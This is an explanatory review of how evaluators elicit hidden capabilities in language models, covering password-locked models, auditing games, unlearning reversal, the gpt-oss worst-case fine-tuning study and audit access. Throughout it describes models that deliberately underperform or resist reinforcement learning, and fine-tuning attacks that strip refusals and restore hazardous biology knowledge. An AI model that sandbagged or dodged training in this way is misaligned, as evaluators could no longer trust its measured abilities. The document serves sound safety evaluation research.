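The evaluator keeps the test tasks out of the training set because the model could otherwise memorise their answers. The test tasks also have to differ enough from the training tasks that the model can't succeed by copying what it saw in training. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained several models on the record of a single won game of noughts and crosses. Most of the models then won nearly every game, but their opponent always played the same way, so they only had to repeat the moves.

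The 10 tasks for choosing settings prevent a smaller error. If the evaluator instead checked the test score at every stage of training and reported the highest, that score would partly reflect luck. Taylor and colleagues chose the stage with the largest gain on the test itself, which is reasonable for finding out whether a model is hiding something but makes the size of the gain less reliable.

### Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations

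In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator supplies demonstrations, which are tasks paired with good answers. She can write the answers herself, hire experts or take them from a stronger model. Training then adjusts the weights to make the demonstrated answers more probable. For a task x with a demonstrated answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, it minimises

loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)],

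where each P is the probability the model assigns to the next demonstrated token after reading the task and the answer so far. The loss reaches zero if the model assigns every one of those tokens a probability of 1.

Small changes in the probability of each token compound over a long answer. If a model gives each token of a 50-token answer a probability of 90%, it will produce that exact answer about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per token, it will do so about 61% of the time.

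Fine-tuning on demonstrations can work with few examples and little computing power, but someone has to be able to produce good answers. It can fail if the demonstrations contain mistakes, if the model can't imitate them, or if there are so few that the model memorises them without improving on other tasks. It is least dependable when a model may be better at the task than anyone available to demonstrate it.

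### Reinforcement learning on scored attempts

With reinforcement learning, the evaluator needs a way to recognise a good answer but doesn't have to supply one. Her script already does this for the password tasks. A simple version of the training goes as follows:

1. The model attempts the training tasks, usually several times each.
2. The script gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the password appears and 0 if it doesn't.
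3. Training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more probable.
4. The updated model tries again, and the cycle repeats.

Reinforcement learning trains a model to maximise its average reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, that average is pass@1 on the training tasks, which is what a single-run test estimates. So if a model solves a task only once in many attempts, reinforcement learning may make it succeed much more often.

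But reinforcement learning requires the model to succeed at least once first. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, a round of 640 attempts has a 53% chance of containing no successes. If the model never solves the task, training has nothing to reinforce. Generating and scoring so many attempts also takes much more computation than training on a few demonstrations.

If the scoring program accepts a wrong answer or leaves a way to cheat, training will reinforce that behaviour along with honest successes. A model that recognises the purpose of the training could also avoid succeeding, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that models built to resist reinforcement learning can do so.

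### Why training can succeed where prompts fail

A tester who varies the prompt is searching for words that make the model show what it can do, but she can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. She also learns little from a failed prompt about what to try next.

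Supervised fine-tuning is more guided than trying different prompts. The training software calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would make the demonstrated answer more probable, then adjusts all the weights accordingly. The tester has to know what a good answer looks like, but not which prompt would have elicited it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Perez and colleagues (2022) that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who always introduced herself that way would underestimate such a model. Training it on good answers to her usual prompt could weaken the link between the introduction and the quality of the answer, even if she never discovered that link. Training could also teach the model something new, so a higher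 score afterwards doesn't by itself prove that the ability was there before.

### Abilities locked behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well fine-tuning reveals an ability by building models that they knew had one. They trained open models of about 7 billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate the answers of a weaker model, in most cases one with 1 billion weights. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. METR had suggested this kind of check to find out how likely an evaluation is to detect an ability that a model has.

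The four main tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code and answering MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. Each task had between 3,726 and 15,439 problems. The researchers set aside 30% of the problems for recovering the ability and 20% for measuring the result.

On the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while MMLU took a few hundred. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, which carries little information and is easy to memorise.

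The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Models trained on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama-7B but often stayed well below their full ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Even with good demonstrations, the models fell well short of their full ability at explaining faults in code, probably because they couldn't imitate the demonstrations well.

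Recovery often spread from one subject to another. After training on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, for example, the models recovered their performance in the other areas too, and this usually held even when each area had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject in which a model had no hidden abilities did little to recover its hidden abilities in other subjects. An evaluator who trains a model on a harmless subject therefore can't assume that this has brought out its abilities in a dangerous one.

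The researchers also tried recovering the ability using rewards, without good demonstrations. In one version, the locked model made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 each time. This recovered most of the ability to write programs and explain faults but worked less well on mathematics. There, the weaker model's answers were so poor that the locked model rarely found a correct solution by imitating them. When the locked model had learned to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

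In the formula for interpreting a failed test, d is the chance that a test reveals an ability the model has. These experiments suggest that d can be high for fine-tuning on good demonstrations. But the researchers measured it for abilities they had planted, and there are two reasons to expect a lower figure for natural ones. The models had been specially trained in the ability they were hiding, which may have made it unusually easy to bring out. Their bad answers also imitated real attempts, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point.

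The way the researchers planted the lock may also have made it easy to remove. To check this, they trained tiny models to solve a toy problem, some with the lock from the start of training and others with it added afterwards. Removing a lock present from the start took two to four times as many demonstrations, but a fairly small number was still enough.

### A larger model and a blind test

Taylor and colleagues repeated the one-demonstration experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times larger. One team made five models, two of which hid an ability behind a password. A second team had to identify which ones did. Without training the models, it classified only one of the five correctly.

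The second team then trained each model on one correct transcript per test. The first hidden-ability model, Cedar, improved on every test where it had been underperforming and scored higher than it had with the password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on capture-the-flag hacking tasks. The team ran out of time to train it on those, and training it on other tasks did not change its hacking score, so the team judged it harmless. When the researchers later trained it on one hacking demonstration, its score rose by about 35 points.

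One demonstration was therefore enough to reveal both abilities, but for Oak it had to come from the right task. The size of the gain was also a poor measure of how much of Oak's ability was hidden, because the password raised its score by only 13 points. Some models without hidden abilities improved too, one of them by 10 points on difficult science questions. Partly for that reason, the second team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

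The same experiment suggests that tests of helpful-only models may still understate what they can do. The second team trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on the capability tests mostly fell as well, and the hidden abilities stayed hidden. Earlier work had recovered hidden performance this way, and Taylor and colleagues suggest that it succeeded because its training examples were much closer to the tests.

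Cedar and Oak were much larger than Greenblatt's models, which makes it less likely that one-shot recovery works only on small models. But Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be easier to recover in password-locked models than in models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. A model that underperforms deliberately might also resist the training.

### When a prompt does better than training

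In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) built ordinary password-locked models, then gave some of them further training, called circuit breaking, to make the planted abilities harder to reach. This training makes a model's internal activations, as well as its answers, differ when the password is missing. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of recovering the planted abilities in both types of model.

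The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In prefilling, the tester begins the model's answer with words that commit it to answering correctly. The fine-tuning column shows the mean and standard deviation of five training runs that updated all the weights.

| Model | Prefilled answer | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base version | 57.0 | 57.8 | 28.2 ± 17.1 |
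| Password-locked, instruction-tuned version | 50.3 | 51.4 | 17.8 ± 4.2 |
| Circuit-broken, base version | 60.8 | 26.8 | 58.4 ± 2.3 |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned version | 25.4 | 28.1 | 29.4 ± 10.7 |

On both password-locked models, the two prompting methods did much better than fine-tuning. The demonstrations were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the one task on which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of examples. Niyigaba and colleagues trained on far fewer, which may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. On the circuit-broken base model, examples in the prompt recovered less than half as much as the other two methods. No method was reliably the best, so an evaluator with access to the weights still has reason to try several prompts and report the highest score.

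The fine-tuning results come from a paper that presents a competing method, which adjusts a small number of components inside the model. That method scored about 52% on each password-locked model. Researchers usually have more reason to refine their own method than the ones they compare it with, so more careful fine-tuning might have scored higher than the table shows.

### Five training runs with very different results

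Niyigaba and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning results vary between runs. They instructed ordinary models to answer badly and then trained them on 4, 8 or 16 correct answers, with five independent runs for each number of answers. The table shows the mean score and standard deviation for two models. WMDP has multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and ARC-Challenge has school science questions.

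| Model | Training examples | MMLU | WMDP | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | none | 24.3 | 24.8 | 16.5 |
| | 4 | 68.1 ± 9.4 | 58.6 ± 7.5 | 86.1 ± 9.9 |
| | 8 | 69.9 ± 1.8 | 59.1 ± 2.6 | 89.4 ± 1.8 |
| | 16 | 67.9 ± 3.3 | 60.3 ± 4.1 | 89.5 ± 2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 27.3 | 30.3 | 17.8 |
| | 4 | 63.6 ± 19.3 | 54.8 ± 14.5 | 77.0 ± 32.4 |
| | 8 | 66.0 ± 13.1 | 59.5 ± 6.0 | 79.4 ± 25.0 |
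| | 16 | 73.8 ± 2.0 | 64.1 ± 0.9 | 91.8 ± 1.0 |

Training on four examples raised every average substantially, but Qwen3-32B's results varied widely between runs. Training seems to have worked almost completely in four of its five runs and hardly at all in the other. The standard deviation of 32.4 points on ARC-Challenge would result if four runs scored about 91% and the fifth about 19%, close to the score before training. The MMLU and WMDP figures fit the same pattern.

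An evaluator who trained the model only once could have had the bad run and concluded that the model lacked the ability. Like a single attempt at a task, a single training run can produce a false negative. If one run in five fails this way, independently of the others, three runs will all fail less than 1% of the time. Sixteen examples almost removed the problem for Qwen3-32B. For Mistral-24B, most of the improvement in consistency came between four and eight examples.

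These models had the ability and were following an instruction to hide it, so it was easy to bring out in most runs. The experiment can't show how much the results would vary for an ability that a model shows poorly for some other reason. Given its results, though, a claim that fine-tuning failed to bring out an ability is weak unless the evaluator reports how many examples and training runs she used.

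### Using fine-tuning to anticipate later attacks

A developer may want to know what users could get from a model with prompts that nobody has invented yet. Che and colleagues tested whether changing a model's weights or activations could reveal this. They worked with unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. They used eight unlearning methods to make 64 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with less knowledge of hazardous biology, and added one version that other researchers had published.

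They then attacked each of the 65 models in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the input, and the other six changed the model itself. The original model had answered 70% of the biology questions in WMDP correctly, where guessing would give 25%. For the best version from each unlearning method, the scores were as follows:

| Condition | Score on WMDP's biology questions |
|---|---|
| After unlearning | 24–32% |
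| With the best of the five input attacks | 27–39% |
| With the best attack on the model itself, seven methods | 57–71% |
| With the best attack on the model itself, eighth method | 36% |

Someone who tested only with prompts would have concluded that unlearning had removed most of the knowledge. Fine-tuning brought much of it back within 16 training steps, using at most 128 examples. The eighth method held up better, but it also badly damaged the model's ability to write fluently.

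On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two types of fine-tuning raised the score at least as much as the best input attack did. AISI then ran a private attack that the researchers who had built the tests couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. So for these models, the score after fine-tuning was usually a safe overestimate of what a new prompt would bring out.

It was often a large overestimate, though. Milder changes, such as fine-tuning on harmless text or disturbing the model's activations, may be better for predicting how well a prompt attack will work, and not just setting an upper limit, because their effects correlated with those of prompt attacks. Che and colleagues also used sets of four attacks to predict the worst result from prompts. The correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the sets could include attacks on the model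 itself. The correlations were weaker for AISI's private attack.

All 65 models came from one small model, and most were successive stages of the same eight training processes, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests. They also had the knowledge before the researchers tried to remove it, whereas a frontier model that scores low on a hazardous task may never have had the ability. And because AISI's test had five exceptions, a fine-tuned score isn't a proven upper bound on ability, even for models of this kind.

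### The worst case for gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. It was an ordinary, fairly capable model with no deliberately planted ability. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

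The biology version improved substantially on many tests. The released model scored zero on a set of long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the biology version scored above OpenAI's human expert baseline of about 20%. The biology version stayed below the expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had added training data for that skill.

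OpenAI compared the trained gpt-oss with a version of its closed model o3 that didn't refuse. gpt-oss scored one point higher on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

Training for hacking achieved much less. After training on 264 practice challenges, gpt-oss scored slightly higher on harder, professional-level ones, but the change was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful runs didn't help either.

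Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and training gpt-oss to browse the web. Neither helped with hacking, because the model had never refused the hacking tests and rarely found anything useful online. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in those general skills.

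OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. For biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without special training. Both findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

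A company's own test of a product it wants to release deserves some scepticism, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the model's maximum capability. They used small training sets and simple scaffolds, and didn't try restoring the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison understates what those models could do if someone fine-tuned them for misuse. Correcting this would make gpt-oss look like a smaller advance, which would strengthen OpenAI's case that the release added little risk.

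The experiment is the best public evidence here about an ordinary model, and it suggests that the benefit of fine-tuning depends on what limits the model. In biology, where the obstacles were refusals and poor use of a browser, training raised gpt-oss's scores a great deal. A short period of specialised training added little in hacking, because the model lacked general skill at long tasks. A customer-style test would therefore have understated its abilities badly in biology but only slightly in hacking.

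### Closed frontier models

A brief search found no 2026 studies that fine-tuned a closed frontier model for a particular task and published its scores before and after. Developers may have done such tests without publishing them. The results for planted abilities and from the gpt-oss experiment all come from open models.

METR's 2024 study offers a rough comparison for an older closed model, since most of the improvement it measured came from OpenAI's further training of GPT-4. But OpenAI was training a raw model broadly, with much more data than an evaluator would have for a single kind of task, so the study doesn't show how much a short round of fine-tuning would add to a finished model.

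The gpt-oss hacking result suggests that task-specific fine-tuning would add little in areas where the developer has already trained the model heavily. Larger gains, if there are any, are more likely in subjects that developers deliberately leave out of training, such as weapons design. The gpt-oss biology result supports this only weakly, because so much of the improvement came from removing refusals and from browsing.

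## Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

When the hypothetical evaluator fine-tuned her model on 50 password tasks, its score on the test tasks rose from 12.5% to 40%. A sceptic could argue that the training taught the model something it hadn't known, so 12.5% was a fair score for the model she set out to test. This objection gets stronger with more training data. Almost any model will improve at almost any task given enough worked examples, so a score after heavy fine-tuning may reflect the training data more than the model's original ability.

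In the experiments with password-locked models, the researchers knew the ability was there because they had planted it. With an ordinary model, the evaluator has to infer it from four kinds of evidence:

- how few examples the improvement takes;
- whether it carries over to tasks unlike the training tasks;
- whether a weaker model improves as much on the same data;
- whether the untrained model sometimes succeeds when it gets many attempts.

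### How much the training data had to supply

If a model can already do a task and only needs to know which ability to use, one example may be enough. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question "What is 2 + 2?" Reasonable answers include "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". A single solved question shows the model which sort of answer the tester wants, and the model can then produce it using arithmetic it already knows.

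To measure how much a model takes from its training data, they record its loss on each answer just before training on it, in bits (−log₂ of the answer's probability). They add up these losses over the first pass through the data, then subtract what the finished model would lose on the same number of new examples:

excess description length = (sum of the losses before training on each of n examples) − n × (average loss of the finished model on new examples)

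Suppose a model starts by guessing on four-option questions, a loss of 2 bits per answer, and ends up giving the right answer a probability of 90%, a loss of 0.15 bits. If it reaches that level after three examples, it has absorbed about 5.5 bits of information from them. If its loss falls in a straight line over 1,000 examples, it has absorbed about 920 bits. The scores before and after training are the same in both cases, but the data had to supply far more information in the second.

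Donoway and colleagues also expect each further example to add less than the last when training brings out an existing ability. When training has to teach a task with several parts, the amount the model absorbs per example may rise for a while, because it can't do the task until it has seen most of the parts. They report that this pattern held across Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. When they taught a model multiplication beforehand in a different notation, it later needed 10 to 100 times less information to learn the target task. This is their best evidence, because they changed whether the model had the skill and the measurement changed as well. *Bits That Count* (2026), a follow-up, reports that in many cases a few bits from a single example could unlock a large fraction of a model's best performance.

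An earlier paper led by Donoway, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), restricts training to a small part of the model. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred parameters of 32 bits each hold at most 400 bytes, which leaves little room for new knowledge. Most of what the model needed must therefore already have been in the other weights.

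Part of such a gain may come from learning the answer format. A model picks up a format quickly even if it still has to learn the task, so the gain from the first few examples can look like elicitation even when the rest of the training is teaching. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer, not the words around it. Their measure depends on the training settings, and so far it covers only supervised fine-tuning. There is also no natural cut-off between the two cases, since a model may already be able to do half the steps of a task and need to learn the others.

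### Carry-over and weaker models

If training on algebra also improves a model's geometry, the algebra examples can't have supplied the geometry. This carry-over suggests that the model already had the broader ability, although training can also teach a general skill, such as using a web browser, that helps with many tasks. A lack of carry-over is weaker evidence that the model lacked the ability. One password-locked model's hacking ability stayed hidden when researchers trained it on other tasks, but appeared after one hacking demonstration.

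Training a weaker model on the same data helps show how much of the stronger model's score came from the data. If the weaker model reaches the same score, the data were enough to produce it, and the stronger model's score is little evidence that it had the ability before fine-tuning. If the stronger model scores much higher, it may already have had the ability, or it may just learn faster.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

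Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* presents the view that the later stages of training mostly draw out what a model learned from the text it was first trained on. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a version of this view for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They gave open models many attempts at each problem, both before and after the training.

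The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. Training had made the models succeed more often on problems they could already solve sometimes, but they had lost some of their rarer solutions.

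Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions the models had solved. On 24 of 25 such questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model reached the right answer by sound reasoning at least once. On a harder competition set, it did so on 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. They also found that the original models gave a reasonable probability to the solutions the trained models wrote.

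This suggests that a higher score after reinforcement learning often reflects an ability that an evaluator could also have found by giving the original model many attempts. But she has to limit the number of attempts because, as Yue and colleagues concede, with an astronomical number even random text would eventually contain a correct solution. They relied on results from realistic numbers such as 128 and 1,024.

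Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accept much of this result and trace it to the way a common training algorithm works. The algorithm compares each attempt at a problem with the whole group of attempts at it:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If every attempt fails, every reward is 0 and so is the average, which makes every advantage 0 (the software adds a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero). The model then learns nothing from the problem.

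Cai and colleagues got around this by showing each model a few solutions from a teacher before reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they picked 10 problems the model had solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 it hadn't solved in 256. They measured the share of problems on three mathematics benchmarks that each model could solve at least once in 256 attempts. Averaged over five models, that share rose by 9.8 points with this method and fell by 0.5 with reinforcement learning alone.

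Here the evidence is mixed. A few dozen solutions are very little data, which suggests that fine-tuning revealed an existing ability. But the models then solved problems they had previously failed 256 times, so it may have taught them something new. Those failures aren't conclusive, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The original model may already have been able to solve some of these problems.

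The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions can add new ways of reasoning. Their negative result concerns the reinforcement learning methods in use at the time, and Cai and colleagues cite other work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve. So an evaluator who reports a score after reinforcement learning can't assume that the training only revealed an existing ability, particularly if it was long or included examples from a stronger model.

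### A small trained model against a frontier model

*OraclePhys* (Li, Song and colleagues, August 2026) shows how easily a reader could mistake teaching for elicitation. It gives a model written descriptions of steel building frames, including their beams, columns, braces, damage and sideways load, and asks it to rank each frame's storeys by how much they deform. The score is the share of frames for which the model puts the right storey first, and an engineering program supplies the correct answers. The model was trained on frames with three or four storeys and tested on frames with five or six.

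The table gives the scores on 150 of the harder test frames. Guessing would score about 0.18.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| 30-line physics formula | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no examples | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 32 worked examples | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 0.73 |
| Specialist network trained only on frames | 0.73 |

The trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, beat Opus by 0.30 when Opus was given 32 examples and by 0.23 when it was given none. The second comparison is fairer, since the examples didn't help Opus and may have hurt it. Li and colleagues describe the training data as about 4,000 structures, but the final model had also trained on a second set of 3,760 harder structures, followed by a round of reinforcement learning. After training on the first set alone, Qwen3-8B scored 0.66.

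The 0.30 is a difference between two models, and nobody fine-tuned Opus, so it does not show that Opus has an elicitation gap of that size.

The evidence about Qwen3-8B itself points to teaching:

- Few examples did little. On an easier set of frames the untrained model scored 0.25, and two worked examples raised this only to 0.30. Training kept improving the score until the model had seen about 1,000 structures.
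- The gain didn't carry over. Li and colleagues built a closely matching task about heat flow, and a model trained on frames scored 0.13 on it, where guessing would score 0.19.
- Other models gained as much. On the easier frames, training took Llama-3.1-8B from 0.19 to 0.91 and Qwen3-8B from 0.25 to 0.86. The specialist network, which has no language training at all, tied with Qwen3-8B on the harder frames, though it received each frame as structured data.

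Giving the model many attempts would not show whether it already had the ability, because there are only five or six storeys to choose from and 50 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Learning the format doesn't explain the gain, because when Li and colleagues trained a model on answers in the right format but in shuffled order, it scored 0.24, about the same as the untrained model.

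Opus might well learn the task from the same data, as two much smaller models did. That would show that it can learn to analyse frames, but not that it already could. The test may still understate what an engineer could get from Opus, because Opus had no tools in the test. Li and colleagues expect that a model with tools would probably solve the task.

### When the difference stops mattering

Suppose a government wants to know what criminals could do with a model whose weights are public. If the criminals could obtain the training data and afford the computing, fine-tuning counts as an achievable condition for them. Whether it reveals a dangerous ability or teaches it then makes little difference, because they end up with the same model either way. Li and colleagues' whole project took about 300 hours on consumer graphics cards, although the language models it started from took far more computing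 to build.

Training data may be harder to get than computing power. If an evaluator fine-tunes a model on secret records from a weapons laboratory, the model's score will overstate what a criminal without those records could achieve with it. In the frames study, the correct answers came from an engineering program, and anyone who has the program can analyse a frame without a language model.

The difference still matters for a closed model that customers can only prompt. Someone may stumble on a prompt that brings out an existing ability, but a short prompt is much less likely to teach an ability that would take thousands of training examples. Donoway and colleagues make the related point that someone with few resources may be able to elicit an existing ability, while having to teach a new one is a higher and more predictable barrier.

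Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it also matters for deciding whether to release a model. If any small open model learns the same dangerous task from the same data, withholding one of those models gives little protection, and restricting the data might give more.

### What a failed fine-tune proves

If the score stays at 12.5% after the evaluator's training, the model may still be able to do the other tasks. The training may have failed, and Greenblatt and colleagues note that fine-tuning doesn't show what the model could do with better tools, a better scaffold or a much larger training run.

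*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out what a developer would have to show before treating a low score as an upper bound. It distinguishes two kinds of bound.

One kind of bound is on what people could do with the model. A team of testers plays the role of the attackers, and the bound is good if the team has more labour and skill than they do. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. No team could match the whole machine-learning research community, which may keep finding better ways to use an open model for years.

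The other kind limits what the model itself might do in use, where inputs may bring out behaviour the tests missed. Comparing testers with attackers doesn't help here, so the developer needs an argument about why the model might do worse in the test than in use.

Redwood thinks that prompting a helpful-only model can be enough if three claims hold:

1. The developer has listed the plausible reasons for the model to underperform. It might still be averse to harmful tasks, for example, or it might imitate how a person would do a task when another method would suit it better.
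2. Helpful-only training removes most of them. This works for problems that also appear during that training. An aversion to harm probably would appear, as long as the training includes some dangerous tasks.
3. Any that remain are unlikely.

The main doubt about the third claim is that a model might deliberately underperform. A developer who can't rule this out would need to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task.

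Fine-tuning depends on its own assumptions, including that a model that would underperform on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks. Dividing the tasks at random helps, but Redwood points out that it gives no guarantee when there are only ten tasks, because a task in the test half may be unlike all five in the training half.

The training also has to penalise underperformance. It won't if graders can't tell good work from mediocre work, or if the people writing demonstrations are worse at the task than the model could be. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training an agent to copy the experts could remove a strategy that suits it.

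Finally, penalising underperformance in training has to actually remove it. A handful of expensive demonstrations may be too few to do this. A model might also have abilities that developers don't know how to train directly. Redwood imagines a model that can learn from its own experience over a month, an ability it developed from training on much shorter periods.

The evaluator's experiment meets some of these conditions. She divided 100 similar tasks at random, and her script recognises a correct input. It is unclear whether 50 training tasks were enough, but she could get some evidence by trying the same training on a password-locked copy of the model. Redwood recommends such stress tests but notes that they can show only that training recovers performance the researchers have already seen, so they can't rule out a higher level that nobody has managed to bring out.

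### Safety margins and repeated tests

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. In their view, testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do, and later training, scaffolds or ways of using it may draw out abilities they missed.

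Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo originally exploited only 5% of one common type of memory error. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% in several. They add that models can learn during a task, so a model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous job may learn what it lacks while doing the job.

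Barnett and Thiergart go too far in saying that evaluations don't provide strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, since a thorough enough test can. They also allow an exception for misuse, where the only abilities that matter are those people can draw out. Evaluators could assess that risk if they were consistently better than attackers at drawing out abilities, particularly if only the evaluators could fine-tune the model. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations fall short of that standard, and they note that attackers would be on nearly equal terms with evaluators if the weights leaked.

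Redwood Research suggests that a developer can allow for imperfect bounds by leaving a safety margin between the measured score and the level it considers dangerous, so that the conclusion holds despite some error in the elicitation. The developer can then repeat the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve.

Suppose a developer decides that a model would be dangerous if it could complete 50% of a set of attacks, and its best elicitation produces a score of 20%, which leaves a margin of 30 points. If a better scaffold raises the score to 35% six months later, the developer can still add safeguards before anyone reaches 50%. But an improvement like the one from 5% to 71% would cross the whole margin in one step, and an attacker might find it before the next test. The margin therefore has to be at least as large as the jumps that new methods have produced on similar tasks. For hacking,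 only models that score close to zero may have that much margin.

Repeated testing also works only while the developer controls the model. If the weights are public or stolen, a new test can show that the old bound was wrong, but the developer can't withdraw the model.

The method is least convincing for abilities that no person has. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers can't train a model on examples they don't have, such as undiscovered kinds of security flaw. Reinforcement learning solves this problem only if the model sometimes succeeds and the developer can tell when it has. A developer can more easily defend a narrower claim, for example that criminals using published methods won't get above 35% on these attacks before the next test, provided the weights stay secure.

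## What access, time and computing power auditors need

To support a claim about what criminals could get from a model, evaluators have to test it at least as hard as criminals would. Outside evaluators need the developer's help for much of this, and what they have to ask for depends on which obstacle they want to remove.

| What hides the ability | What removes the obstacle | What the evaluator has to obtain |
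|---|---|---|
| Too few attempts | Repeated runs | A high rate limit and money for queries |
| A small computing budget | Longer runs | Token limits in the tens of millions for the longest tasks |
| Plain prompts and missing tools | A suitable scaffold | Working time, and the developer's advice on set-up |
| Refusals and classifiers | A version without safeguards | A helpful-only model, with the classifiers switched off |
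| No training on the task | Fine-tuning | A way to train the model, training tasks and computing power |

A customer with enough money and a high rate limit can do a lot about the first three obstacles. AISI paid about $10 for an average run with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. The rate limit may be a bigger problem than the price. If each run used 5 million tokens, the 1,000 runs would take almost five weeks on an account limited to 100,000 tokens a minute.

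Unless the weights are public, auditors need the developer's cooperation to overcome the last two obstacles. Repeating a request doesn't help if a classifier blocks it every time.

### The case against black-box audits

Much of the current debate about access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor see everything inside the model, including its weights and activations, and train it further. Grey-box access lies between the two. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and tested the model, such as code, training data and internal test results. As far as they could tell from public information in early 2024, external audits of the leading models had all been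 black-box, with little documentation.

They argue that an auditor's results partly reflect her guesses about which inputs matter, because she can try only a tiny share of the possible ones. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a model will never behave in a certain way. The auditor also can't test the input and output filters separately from the model, so she may not know whether the model or a filter produced a result.

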